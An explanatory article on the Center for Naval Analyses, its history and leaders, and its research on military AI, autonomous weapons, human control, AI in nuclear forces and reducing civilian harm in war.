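# CNA (Center for Naval Analyses): Its Leaders and Its Research on Military AI and Autonomy

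## What is CNA, and who leads it and its AI work?

CNA is a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia, with nearly 700 employees. It analyzes problems for the US government, above all for the Navy and the Marine Corps. It has two parts. The Center for Naval Analyses works for the Department of the Navy and other defense clients, while the Institute for Public Research works for civilian agencies, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to city police departments. CNA takes its name from the Center for Naval Analyses, the older of the two, though it now tells journalists that the name is not an acronym. It has no connection with the insurer CNA Financial. Since 2017 it has had a center for artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, and its analysts have published studies on AI safety, human control of weapons, civilian casualties and the Chinese military's use of AI.

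The Center for Naval Analyses is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run body with a long-term government sponsor, in this case the Department of the Navy. It is the only FFRDC that CNA operates, and CNA as a whole is not an FFRDC. Microsoft's article about a software project, *CNA and Cloudforce deploy trusted AI to advance national security work* (2025), gets this wrong. The distinction matters because CNA's Institute for Public Research is outside the FFRDC and can take on work without involving the Navy.

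### From hunting submarines to a general research house

In the first half of 1942 German submarines sank more than 400 ships off the Atlantic coast of North America, and nobody in the US government had the job of studying why the hunt for them was failing. Boroughs (2017), in *The Story of CNA*, tells how Captain Wilder Baker, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's new antisubmarine unit, gave that job to Philip Morse, a 38-year-old physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Morse started on April 1, 1942. Within a month he had seven scientists, under the name Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. (Boroughs is CNA's own staff writer, so this is a house history, though he leans on earlier books for the war years.)

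What the group did is now usually called operations analysis: the use of data from real operations and exercises to improve how forces use what they already have. One of the search equations from those years, which CNA still teaches to new analysts, gives the chance p of finding a target:

p = 1 − e^(−SRt/A)

On the usual reading, a searcher follows a random path through an area A at speed S for time t, watching a strip of width R. If an aircraft sweeps a strip whose total area equals the search area, so that SRt = A, its chance of a sighting is about 63 percent rather than 100, because random tracks overlap. Doubling the flying time raises the chance to about 86 percent.

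The equation's results are only as accurate as the value of R, and the Navy's reports from submarine hunters were too haphazard to show how far away a crew could actually spot a submarine. So Morse insisted, against resistance, on sending civilians to the bases to collect the numbers themselves. This practice became what CNA calls its Field Program, which still places analysts with Navy and Marine commands.

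The group's work on depth charges is the clearest early example. In the first half of 1942, only 2 percent of attacks on U-boats sank one. Crews were setting their charges to explode as deep as 75 feet, and the analysts calculated that by the time a submarine had dived that far, nobody could guess which way it had turned. The Navy banned air attacks on submarines that had been under for more than 30 seconds. William Shockley, the group's research director and later a Nobel laureate for his work on transistors, advised a setting of 25 feet. According to Boroughs, the aircraft's kill rate rose fivefold. British charges already exploded closer to the surface, so the idea was not entirely new, but the improvement came from changing the setting and the rules, without a new weapon.

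After the war the Navy kept 25 of the scientists on as the Operations Evaluation Group, under a contract held by MIT. Other groups formed alongside it, including one for long-range planning, one for basic research and a separate Institute for Naval Studies. In 1962 the Navy merged them all into the Center for Naval Analyses. The Franklin Institute, the University of Rochester and the Hudson Institute managed the contract in turn after MIT. Outside management was meant to protect the analysts' independence, but by the 1980s the changes of sponsor were causing instability. In 1990 the organization became an independent nonprofit under a board of trustees.

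The Cold War was ending, and the Navy's budget for analysis was about to come under pressure. CNA had done some civilian work in the 1970s, but each contract had to go through the Navy. Independence removed that requirement, and in 1993 CNA's managers set up the Institute for Public Research to handle all non-defense work. By 2017 about a quarter of CNA's analysts worked there.

### The line of leaders

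The head of the whole organization is easy to confuse with the head of the Center for Naval Analyses, which has been only one part of CNA since CNA became independent in 1990. Before then, the two jobs were the same.

Morse led the wartime group, then returned to MIT. Jacinto Steinhardt, a chemist who had planned the air searches that caught four out of five German blockade runners in the South Atlantic, succeeded him. Steinhardt ran the Operations Evaluation Group for 16 years and left after the 1962 merger. He removed at least 6 percent of his staff each year and distrusted any analyst whom the admirals liked too much. Charles DiBona was president of the Center for Naval Analyses in the 1970s. Phil DePoy, who had first heard of the organization in a course Morse taught at MIT, was president from 1985 to 1990. CNA's obituary, *Remembering Phil DePoy, 1935–2025* (2025), credits him with leading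 CNA to independence. A former deputy attributed CNA's survival in those years to the Navy's trust in DePoy.

Robert Murray, a former under secretary of the Navy, led CNA from 1990 to 2015. He chose to diversify CNA's work rather than let it shrink. He sent analysts to look for work at civilian agencies, and in 1998 he hired David Finkelstein, a former Army officer with a doctorate in Chinese history, who built CNA's large China research group. Katherine McGrady succeeded Murray.

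The heads of the Center for Naval Analyses have included Christine Fox, Paul Speer and Mark Geis. Fox later served as acting deputy secretary of defense in 2013 and 2014. Inside Defense reported that McGrady was acting president of the center when the trustees chose her to replace Murray. In January 2022 she appointed Andrew Mara to head the center. Mara, a molecular biologist, had spent 11 years in the Pentagon's office for cost assessment and program evaluation. Jeffery Peterson, a retired Marine colonel who had researched recruiting and manpower, was acting head by September 2024. That October, CNA confirmed him as executive vice president, in charge of about 375 analysts.

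### Katherine McGrady

McGrady is a polymer chemist with a doctorate from the University of Michigan. DePoy hired her as an analyst in 1988, and two years later she was in Saudi Arabia with the Marines, preparing for war with Iraq.

At a logistics meeting there, officers were planning to hold only small numbers of Iraqi prisoners. They had trained for stiff opposition and expected it. McGrady asked what they would do if Iraqi soldiers surrendered in large numbers. The officers dismissed the question, but a colonel took her aside afterward and told her to write a plan for that and keep it in her pocket. When that happened, he came back for the plan. She took it out of her utility trousers, and he unfolded it on the table and told the others they would follow it.

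This story is a fair example of the method, though it involves no equations and rests on McGrady's own recollection in Boroughs's history. The existing plan depended on one assumption, that the enemy would fight, and nobody in the room had checked it. Preparing for the opposite took a few sheets of paper. McGrady told Boroughs that CNA trains its analysts "to think about what's not being planned for."

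She also deployed to Somalia, and the Navy gave her its Superior Public Service Award for her work in the Gulf. She later directed CNA's Marine Corps Program and a division that studied problems common to the Navy and the Marines. She became senior vice president for research in 2004, executive vice president in 2006 and CNA's first chief operating officer in 2009. She is the first woman to lead the organization. CNA's official biography, *Katherine A.W. McGrady, Ph.D*, still lists her as president and chief executive, and its *News Releases* for 2025 announce no successor. She very likely still held the post in late 2026, though neither page has a date from that autumn.

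McGrady's role in the AI work is executive, while her analysts have made the arguments about what AI should be allowed to do in war. The first AI center opened two years into her tenure. *Katherine McGrady*, a biography on the website of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory board on which she has sat, credits her with taking CNA into unmanned and autonomous systems and bringing attention to AI and machine learning. When Dennis Crall, a retired Marine lieutenant general, joined the trustees in July 2023, she welcomed him partly for his experience advising military leaders on AI strategy, according to CNA (2023). In October 2024 she introduced the CNA Innovation Incubator, a showcase for research that CNA funds itself, whose themes include AI and autonomy.

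### Larry Lewis and the first AI center

CNA launched the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on October 20, 2017, with Larry Lewis as founding director. Lewis, who holds a doctorate in quantum chemistry from Rice University, had worked on civilian harm before he turned to AI. At CNA he studied what US forces could learn from their own operations. According to CNA's *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*, those studies included the first analytical work on civilian harm mitigation, the measures militaries take to prevent and respond to deaths, injuries and damage among civilians. He then went to the State Department as senior adviser on civilian harm. CNA credits him with writing the 2016 executive order on civilian casualties.

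He also served on the US delegation to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Lewis therefore came to the new center with experience of those negotiations as well as years of data on how people make fatal mistakes with ordinary weapons. In April 2018 he returned to the UN talks as the center's director and warned that having a human at the trigger would not remove the risks. He has since led CNA's program on civilian harm mitigation and Defense Department projects on AI safety.

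In its mission statement for the center, CNA promised to help the armed forces make good use of AI and autonomous systems. The center's four tasks were to bring together government, industry and academia, conduct research, make recommendations, and find new ways to use the technology. The statement is mostly about military advantage and the rivals who might gain it first. But it also lists unpredictable behavior and civilian casualties among the dangers, and CNA proposed to learn from past operations how to avoid them.

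CNA listed seven people on the core team, which could call on some 250 other researchers. Andy Ilachinski, the principal research scientist, builds mathematical models of complex systems. CNA's *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D* credits him with two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare. In such a model, each simulated soldier or vehicle follows a few simple rules, and the whole force may behave in ways that nobody wrote into those rules. The technique suits robotic swarms, which he also studies. Diane Vavrichek and Anna Williams were research scientists at the center. The list also included Kevin Pollpeter, who studies the Chinese military, and Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military.

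David Broyles, a research team leader, has a background in CNA's field work. He trained as a chemist, like Steinhardt, McGrady and Lewis. He worked in Baghdad during the campaign against roadside bombs, when CNA analysts in Iraq and Virginia exchanged data over a classified network. He later wrote a framework to help the military services decide which uses of AI to pursue first. He and Ilachinski hosted a podcast, "AI with AI" (the second "AI" is Ilachinski's initials), where they discussed new results in machine learning and often cautioned military users.

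### The present center

CNA's center is now called the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a reordering of its old name, and it serves a wider range of customers. *Decision-Making Support to Government Leaders in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a CNA brochure for the center, lists customers including the Space Force, the Pentagon's AI offices, the FAA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. CNA groups the center's services under five headings: choosing uses for AI, building models, fitting them into an agency's work, testing their performance, and writing policy.

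The projects vary widely. CNA drew up two schemes for the Space Force, one for ranking possible AI applications within a mission and one for ranking them across the whole service. It worked with the FAA and NASA to develop a classification of aviation AI that indicates how rigorous the government's approval process should be for each type. It has written algorithms that analyze drone and satellite video as it arrives, and it built a model for Health and Human Services that predicts contract spending. Its gaming team has run games for officials on the effects of AI on "intelligentized warfare," the Chinese military's term for warfare in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and fighting.

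Neither the brochure nor the center's web page, *Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, names a director. The brochure lists two contacts, Broyles and Erin Mohres, who also manages CNA's center for homeland security and infrastructure. The web page quotes Timothy Beres, an executive who has headed the Institute for Public Research, CNA's civilian side. The civilian side's involvement fits the change in emphasis since the first center, whose mission statement was entirely about warfare. The brochure gives as much space to police, disaster response and aviation as to warfare, and its list of risks covers bias, reliability, security and public trust.

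### Morse Code

CNA also uses AI in its own research, through a system called Morse Code, after CNA's founder. It began as an internal project that CNA funded itself. CNA bought most of the technology from outside, though it calls the system "our LLM" (large language model). Cloudforce, a Microsoft partner, supplied the platform, which runs in a version of Microsoft's cloud reserved for US government work. CNA's staff build specialized agents on top of it. Microsoft reports that CNA first gave Morse Code to 250 employees and within a year to everyone. They use it to review literature, generate ideas and look for patterns in data. CNA has also used it to support rapid reporting on natural disasters for FEMA and work on future water security for the Defense Department.

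Gregor Goodman, formerly CNA's chief technology officer, had become its chief AI officer by January 2026, according to Radio and Podcast's *Morse Code Success Stories* (2026). He is the most senior person at CNA with AI in his title, and his job is to match technology to the needs of CNA's largest projects.

In July 2026, CNA was offering four Morse Code agents to governments around the country. They cover reviews conducted after emergencies, police body cameras, election security and the use of AI in criminal justice. Each draws on several hundred research articles and government reports that CNA's experts have chosen. A language model uses these sources to answer questions, under detailed instructions from CNA, and cites the document and page so users can check the answer. Users can also upload their own files. For example, a police department might upload its draft camera policy and ask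 what is missing.

CNA (2026) says this design "greatly reduces AI hallucinations," the false statements that language models present confidently. The reasoning is partly sound, because an answer tied to a page is easier to check than one without a source. But CNA gives no error rate in its brochure, and Microsoft's article is a vendor's success story. The missing error rate is surprising for an organization that began by checking the Navy's sighting reports with its own measurements before trusting them. CNA's chief information officer had talked of opening up "80-plus years of Navy data" to clients, but all four agents cover domestic topics, and their libraries consist of research articles and government reports.

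### Who pays, and what stays closed

The Navy sponsors the Center for Naval Analyses, other agencies commission projects from either part of CNA, and CNA funds some research itself. The Defense Science Board's biography of McGrady describes CNA as a $150 million organization but doesn't break that figure down by sponsor, so it is hard to estimate how much comes from the Navy or how much goes to AI.

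Most of CNA's customers are therefore also the people whose work it judges. Boroughs describes several analysts who held their ground. After the Gulf War, a team under Robin Holliday found that far fewer Tomahawk missiles had hit their targets than the United States had announced. The finding caused some consternation, but the vice chief of naval operations then ordered more studies from CNA. An FAA manager threw one analyst out of his office more than once, but the FAA kept buying the research. Boroughs was writing for CNA and chose these cases, and a history of this kind would probably not include cases where an analyst gave way. Still, the Tomahawk finding was clearly unwelcome, and the Navy later gave Holliday an award.

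Secrecy is the larger limit for an outside reader. *Search and Screening*, the wartime book that set out the mathematics of search, remained classified for more than a decade after the war. CNA's study of the 1991 Gulf War ran to 14 volumes for the Navy and four for the Marine Corps, all classified, and became the main source for the Navy's official history. Much of CNA's current defense work is also classified or restricted. The AI brochure, which was approved for public release, describes most projects in a sentence or two and gives few results. Someone outside the government can learn that CNA has used language-processing software on large volumes of intelligence data, but not how often the software was wrong. The public studies are only those that CNA and its sponsors were willing to release, so CNA may have tested Navy systems that these studies don't mention.

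## What do CNA's researchers say about AI safety and human control of weapons?

Larry Lewis's central argument about autonomous weapons is that having a person at the trigger does not make them safe. *Redefining Human Control*, his paper making this case, was published by CNA (2018) a few weeks before that April's UN talks on such weapons, where some participants wanted a person to make every decision to fire. Lewis studied American operations in Iraq and Afghanistan and found that people making these decisions often fired on the wrong target. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties. He concluded that governments should spread human control over the whole process that leads to an attack, and should judge weapons by how often they hit the wrong people.

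### Control before the trigger

People can shape an attack by an autonomous weapon at many points. Designers and testers determine what the weapon can recognize and how reliably. Governments decide which weapons to buy and under what rules, and their lawyers review each new type. Planners choose the place and the mission, study normal civilian life there, and arrange routes and signals to protect their own side. An operator switches the weapon on. A person may then approve, watch or stop the attack itself. Afterward, analysts can study the mistakes and change the procedures.

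The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already divided this process into development, activation and operation. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof took a broader view, treating the military's whole procedure for choosing and attacking targets as a means of human control. Lewis adopted her view and added cases.

His most detailed case is the loss of a US Navy fighter on April 2, 2003. Two F/A-18s had bombed Baghdad and were flying back south, toward US Army Patriot air-defense missiles in the Karbala Gap. A radar aircraft was tracking the fighters and had reported them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked them, but it did not link its tracks with the radar aircraft's and listed the fighters as unknown. It then classified the leading fighter as a ballistic missile heading for the area the system was defending. The operator ordered the launchers into "operate"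 mode without examining the track. A few seconds later the system fired automatically, destroying the aircraft and killing the pilot.

The last human decision was to change the mode, which was a mistake, but Lewis lists earlier chances to prevent the death. Planners had put Patriots in the Karbala Gap without setting up corridors for aircraft returning to base. The radar aircraft's crew and the Patriot operators did not share the same information about aircraft in the area. The operators' training had put little emphasis on checking their tracks against other information, and nobody consulted a higher headquarters that might have known more. A return corridor would probably have helped most, because the battery would have expected friendly aircraft on that route before anyone had to interpret a radar track.

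The case is less clear than Lewis presents it, because his two accounts differ. In 2018 he wrote that the system fired by itself after the operator changed its mode. In *AI Safety* (2019), he wrote that the system recommended firing and the operator approved. The difference is important in a debate about who should decide to fire. In both accounts, the system made the first mistake and the operator failed to catch it.

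Another of his cases has no such ambiguity. Near Basra, five days before the Patriot shootdown, two American pilots saw orange on a convoy and wondered if it was the panel that marks friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who told them no friendly forces were near. They attacked and killed a British soldier. The pilots had used their judgment, but the controller had given them false information.

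Lewis also thought that obeying the law was too low a standard. He cited a 2015 study of early self-driving cars, which were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate people who broke them. He argued that weapons need the equivalent of defensive driving, such as waiting for a better moment to attack or checking again for civilians. He suggested starting with settings where civilians are rare, such as under water, and moving to harder ones only after learning from the easy ones. He added that if autonomous weapons turned out to be safer for civilians, the law might oblige states to use them, because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions.

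Lewis took this case to the UN twice in 2018. In April he spoke at an event alongside the official talks, with Ekelhof and an Air Force lawyer. According to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*, he said that broader human involvement might work better than having people decide the final engagement. In August he told the delegates, in *CNA Statement to UN Group of Government Experts* (Lewis, 2018), that they had made little progress because they had not defined the problem. He said they were confusing narrow AI, which does one kind of task, with a general AI that might never exist. He was also surprised that experts so worried about civilian casualties had not looked more closely at how those casualties happen.

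It is hard to say how much Lewis influenced the debate. According to CNA's account, the chair, Ambassador Gill, closed the April meeting by proposing a model with human involvement at several stages, which the British delegation nicknamed the "sunrise" chart. But in the same account CNA credits Ekelhof with bringing the idea to the UN in 2016, and Lewis praised similar British and Dutch positions. The chair clearly knew of the idea by 2018, though not necessarily through CNA.

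### Safety advice for the Navy

The 2019 paper had one customer, the office of the Chief of Naval Operations. In it, Lewis complained that the Pentagon was hiring ethicists and drafting ethical principles while safety had become "the forgotten stepchild of ethics." He argued that ethicists could not work out why a weapon fires on its own side, because that takes engineers and people who know military operations.

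He divided the risks into two groups. Bias, unpredictable or unexplainable behavior, and tampering are risks wherever the technology is used. An enemy might plant errors in the data used to train a system. Other risks come from the particular uses the Navy had in mind. A decision aid can mislead the person who relies on it. An autonomous weapon can hit friendly forces because identification equipment fails or because information identifying them never reaches the shooter. It can also hit civilians it fails to detect or mistakes for fighters. An autonomous vessel could stray across a border or collide with another ship, and an adversary might take that as a reason to fight.

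Lewis's naval examples involve poor teamwork between people and machines. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misread the altitude and identification signal of an Iranian airliner and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2017 the USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship whose position was available from an automatic identification system. (Lewis calls the ship a tanker, but it was a container ship.) Neither accident involved AI in the modern sense. In both, as in the Patriot case, a person or system already had the right information, but the people in charge did not use it properly.

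He thought the Navy needed "Goldilocks" trust, neither too much nor too little. In a Georgia Tech experiment, people watched an emergency guide robot go the wrong way, turn in circles or shut down, but still followed it when a staged emergency began. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes made the opposite mistake, choosing familiar equipment over better systems they did not understand.

For autonomous weapons, Lewis proposed nine ways to lower the risk. Several are easiest to see in his example of robotic vessels guarding a port:

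- Placing sensors and weapons farther out gives everyone more time to react.
- The vessels can warn an approaching boat, or try to disable it, before using lethal force.
- A robot can move closer for a better look, since no crew is at risk.
- If jamming cuts its communications, it can return to a set location instead of choosing targets alone.

The other measures include keeping track of who is in the area, adjusting how much the machine does by itself, and using weapons with smaller effects. Lewis does not estimate how much risk any of the nine removes, so the Navy could not have used the paper to decide which to fund first.

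That was partly why he wanted experiments. He recommended that Navy leaders convene a board on AI's uses and dangers, test human-machine teams regularly, revise operating concepts based on the results, and measure performance rigorously instead of asking observers for a simple yes or no. He also recommended that the Navy work with universities and companies and make someone responsible for managing AI risks. He argued that the Navy need not wait for finished technology, since the Marines had developed helicopter tactics before their squadron had any helicopters.

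Lewis wrote that general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all, and limited his advice to software built for one problem. That premise is now outdated, because general-purpose models do many kinds of work, including tasks nobody designed them for. His advice about trust and testing still applies to these models, but it is much harder to list in advance what they might do wrong.

### Turning principles into questions

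In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which required its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. An engineer can't test whether a weapon is "responsible," so in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to replace such words with questions that have checkable answers.

The researchers read almost 200 documents, including military targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, papers by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons, and studies of self-driving cars and facial recognition. They copied out 4,641 concerns, which they call risk elements, and removed duplicates by searching for key words and comparing the matches by hand. Then they cut concerns that autonomy did not create, that had no legal or ethical side, or that nobody could measure or test. They sorted the rest into 13 groups, the "dimensions"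 of the title, and asked Defense Department specialists to comment. The final list has 565 elements, although the form at the front of the document gives 559.

Each element is a question about an intelligent autonomous system (IAS). One is, "Can the IAS communicate system malfunctions to the human operator?" Another is whether it can recognize a red cross or a similar sign that marks people and things as protected from attack. A broader question, which introduces one of the 13 groups, is whether "the degree of autonomous functionality" can be adjusted for changes in how much risk a commander will accept.

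Phrasing the items as questions suits two kinds of user. A program manager buying a system would discard the questions that don't apply and sort the rest into requirements and desirable features. "Can the IAS recognize" then becomes "The IAS shall recognize," and a contractor that fails to deliver may not get paid. A commander would go through the list with a military lawyer before an operation, as a pilot goes through a checklist. If enemy jamming might stop the system from reporting a malfunction, the commander has to reduce that risk, accept it or leave the system behind.

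This is more practical than a set of principles, but a yes-or-no question can obscure how reliably a system works in different conditions. A system might recognize a red cross on a clean white roof and miss it on a muddy truck. The sample contract sentence from Stumborg and colleagues gives no success rate or conditions, and a buyer would have to add both before anyone could test it. They also declined to rank the elements, with good reason. Only two of the documents they read mentioned recognizing surrender, which is plainly important, so counting mentions would be a poor way to rank. Still, a program manager with little money has to rank the elements somehow, and any risk left unaddressed passes to the commander. The researchers recommended that the Pentagon make the approach mandatory and maintain an official list, but CNA could not require it to do so.

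### Nuclear forces

The State Department's arms control bureau asked CNA how AI might change the risk of nuclear war involving the United States, Russia and China. Only a national leader may order a nuclear attack, so a human already makes that decision, but the leader would have minutes to act on what warning systems and advisers reported.

For *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, including Lewis, first reviewed the published research, then searched open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin for ways each country had used AI in its nuclear forces. They used their findings to draw up a notional list of the AI-enabled forces each country might have around 2035. Specialists in AI and nuclear weapons met for two day-long workshops to discuss how those forces might interact in a crisis.

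The authors counted both escalation, whether accidental or chosen by a leader, and a failed nuclear attack as nuclear risks. A failed attack shows the target that its enemy intends to strike but is unable to, which gives the target a strong reason to strike first next time.

They found that AI could raise these risks through technical faults, through the way people use it, and through leaders' uncertainty about how it has changed the military balance. Some faults would come from combinations of systems. For example, one AI might pass launch authority to the most senior surviving official while another sends out launch orders. If the first malfunctioned, the second could transmit an unauthorized order with little time to stop it. Training data is a subtler problem because nearly all of it comes from peacetime. A system might learn that a massive cyberattack could justify a nuclear response.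 But during a major war, the same attack could be a step down from bombing, and the system might recommend escalation just as the enemy was trying to de-escalate.

AI could also lower the risk by making weapons more secure, helping nuclear forces survive an attack, giving leaders more time to decide, and helping to calm a crisis. For other uses, including missile defense and military planning, the researchers could not say whether AI would raise or lower the risk. They recommended safeguards specific to nuclear forces, joint work with the rest of the military, and basic research with other governments, companies and universities.

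McDonnell and colleagues attach no probabilities to any of this, and their workshops produced hypotheses rather than measurements. The evidence on China is especially limited because authoritative Chinese sources contain very little about AI in the country's nuclear forces. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, opened a public discussion of the study in April 2023, according to CNA (2023). Her bureau was evidently interested, but this does not show that it adopted the recommendations.

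### The case for binding limits

The ICRC agrees with Lewis that control should begin early. In 2017 it told UN delegates that control depends on predictability, supervision by people who can intervene, and limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, movement and operating time. But it thought a person would probably have to control the final step too, by firing or by being able to call off the attack. In 2021 it asked governments to adopt binding rules banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest.

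The argument is partly legal. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and to call off an attack if circumstances change. A commander who switched on a weapon hours earlier can hardly make those judgments about an attack he does not know is coming. Campaigners for a treaty also argue that it is morally wrong for a machine to decide who lives and dies, and they ask who would be held responsible for a wrongful death.

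In reply to critics, CNA's Lewis argued that a rule about the decision to fire would miss the earlier failures that cause many deaths, and that governments should concentrate on preventing mistakes. Stumborg and colleagues did not choose between "meaningful human control," the campaigners' phrase, and "appropriate levels of human judgment," the American one. They pointed out that nobody can measure "meaningful" or "appropriate," and that nobody has proved that control reduces risk more than judgment does. They partly accepted the critics' argument about accountability, and one of their 13 groups of questions covers whether a human is legally accountable for every component at every moment of an operation.

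Lewis's incidents show that human control can fail, but not that machines would do better. He picked cases in which something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often soldiers looked again and held their fire. In one of them, a 2010 attack on a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, the helicopter pilots did stop when they saw people in the bright clothes that Afghan women often wear, though by then they had caused 23 civilian casualties.

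The argument has another gap. The earlier checks that Lewis recommends worked in Afghanistan in units whose soldiers still decided when to fire, so their success is good evidence for adding checks but no evidence for removing the soldier. A fair test would compare how often autonomous weapons and people make mistakes on similar missions. Lewis recommended this comparison but had no figures for it. At the end of 2021, Stumborg and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet put forward an American weapon that needed the Pentagon's special review for autonomy.

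Even good figures would not settle the concern that armed robots might make governments readier to go to war because fewer of their own soldiers would die. *Autonomous control is human control*, a contributor's post on the ICRC's blog, suggests that such arguments, if persuasive, might justify a separate requirement for a minimum of human involvement, whatever one's view of control. Lewis's work barely addresses this because it deals with mistakes.

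### Pentagon policy and the UN talks

American policy was close to Lewis's position before he wrote. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Under the 2012 version, senior officials had to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In *Human Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the US government told the UN talks that one purpose of the directive was to minimize "unintended engagements," meaning force that damages people or things its operators did not intend to hit.

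Lewis's goal, fewer "inadvertent engagements," is almost the same. He had served on the American delegation and wrote under a Navy contract, so a skeptical delegate could fairly have questioned how independent his conclusion was. But he asked for more than the policy required, particularly in planning and learning from mistakes.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. It requires officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts so that suppliers cannot impose tighter limits. Stumborg and colleagues, by contrast, had wanted contracts to include additional ethical requirements. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since the Pentagon can still set stricter rules for itself, but a department trying to move quickly is less likely to work through hundreds of questions.

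Support for a treaty has grown at the UN, but states have not agreed on one. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that a Peruvian ambassador proposed negotiations in October 2026 that would complete a draft by 2028. By the middle of the review conference in November, campaigners counted 98 states in favor of binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia then blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028 without a mandate to write a treaty. Any government could adopt Lewis's 2018 proposals, which include shared practices, national policies and better testing, without waiting for a treaty.

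## Can AI reduce harm to civilians in war?

AI could prevent some civilian deaths by alerting soldiers to things they miss, such as a family walking toward a target or a red cross on a roof. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) make this argument in a CNA report, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. They have good evidence from about 2,000 incidents on how such mistakes happen, but very little evidence on whether AI would prevent them.

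### Why civilians get hit

From 2006 to 2008, American and allied commanders in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but the number of incidents kept rising. The commanders assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target, which militaries call collateral damage. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, about half the time troops had instead attacked civilians they mistook for fighters. A more accurate bomb does not help with misidentification, because the crew is aiming at the wrong people.

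This finding goes back to the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Lewis wrote with Sarah Sewall of Harvard in 2010 after General David Petraeus asked for an outside review. Until then, the military had investigated each incident separately, changed its guidance and promised that it would not happen again. Lewis and Sewall reviewed all the potential incidents over several years and compared the different forces operating in the country. Petraeus called their work "the first comprehensive assessment of the problem of civilian protection," according to Just Security's *Larry Lewis*.

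Only the study's executive summary is public, so outsiders can't check its count of the cases. Lewis has also described the main result in slightly different ways. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), an unclassified summary he wrote for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a Pentagon office that studies past operations, calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) attributes "the majority" of incidents to it. The safest reading is that misidentification caused about half of the incidents.

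Some of the dead were farmers digging drainage ditches, whom crews mistook for men burying bombs. Others were just near someone who seemed suspicious. In the 2010 Uruzgan attack, a drone crew wrongly judged two vehicles to be hostile, then assumed the same of a third that joined them.

Misidentification also distorts casualty statistics, because a force that kills a civilian it mistook for a fighter will count him as a dead fighter. On July 5, 2008, American aircraft attacked a group in Deh Bala, in eastern Afghanistan, and a military spokesman said the dead were extremists. The group had been walking to a wedding, but the military accepted this only after local people found and identified the bodies.

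The allied command began tracking civilian casualties in late 2008, originally to rebut accusations. CNA's analysts looked for patterns in these records, other operational data and outside reports. They found, for example, that troops had become more careful about bombing houses, as their orders required, but were still bombing groups of people outdoors. Commanders then clarified the orders. Another rule, meant to protect civilians, had increased total harm. Forces had stopped firing warning shots after the shots hurt a few civilians, which left soldiers without one of their few ways to warn people.

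Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year of the changes that followed CNA's analysis, and then kept falling. Lewis found no sign that the restraint led to more troop deaths or made missions less effective. The improvement is believable, and Lewis and Vavrichek note that the UN acknowledged it. But reliable counts began only in 2009, so there is little earlier data for comparison, and CNA was judging the results of its own advice.

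### Were drones worse than crewed aircraft?

The published summary of Lewis's classified study describes drone strikes in Afghanistan as "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement," as quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013). CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, a 2014 report by Lewis, gives the figure as ten times and the period as 2010 to 2011. In 2013 the Guardian made the broader claim that drones in Afghanistan had caused ten times as many civilian casualties as crewed fighter aircraft, without limiting the comparison to casualties per engagement.

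Lewis later explained, in a reply that appears in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, that an engagement is any use of force against a target and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. A drone attack was therefore ten times as likely to harm at least one civilian. When an attack did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for both kinds of aircraft.

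Even with a higher risk per attack, drones did not necessarily hurt more people in total, because they accounted for only about 5 or 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan in the year to mid-2011. If each release counted as one attack, a tenfold risk would mean that drones carried out somewhat over a third of the harmful attacks and crewed aircraft carried out the rest. This estimate is rough because one attack may involve several weapons.

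The political science blog Duck of Minerva criticized the headlines at the time and noted that outsiders could not verify the finding. That is still the main difficulty, because the public summary does not give the number of attacks by each kind of aircraft or the number that harmed civilians. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the difference might be due to chance. Drones may also have flown harder missions. And the comparison may count against crewed aircraft some mistakes that began with a drone's video, as in Uruzgan, where helicopters made the attack.

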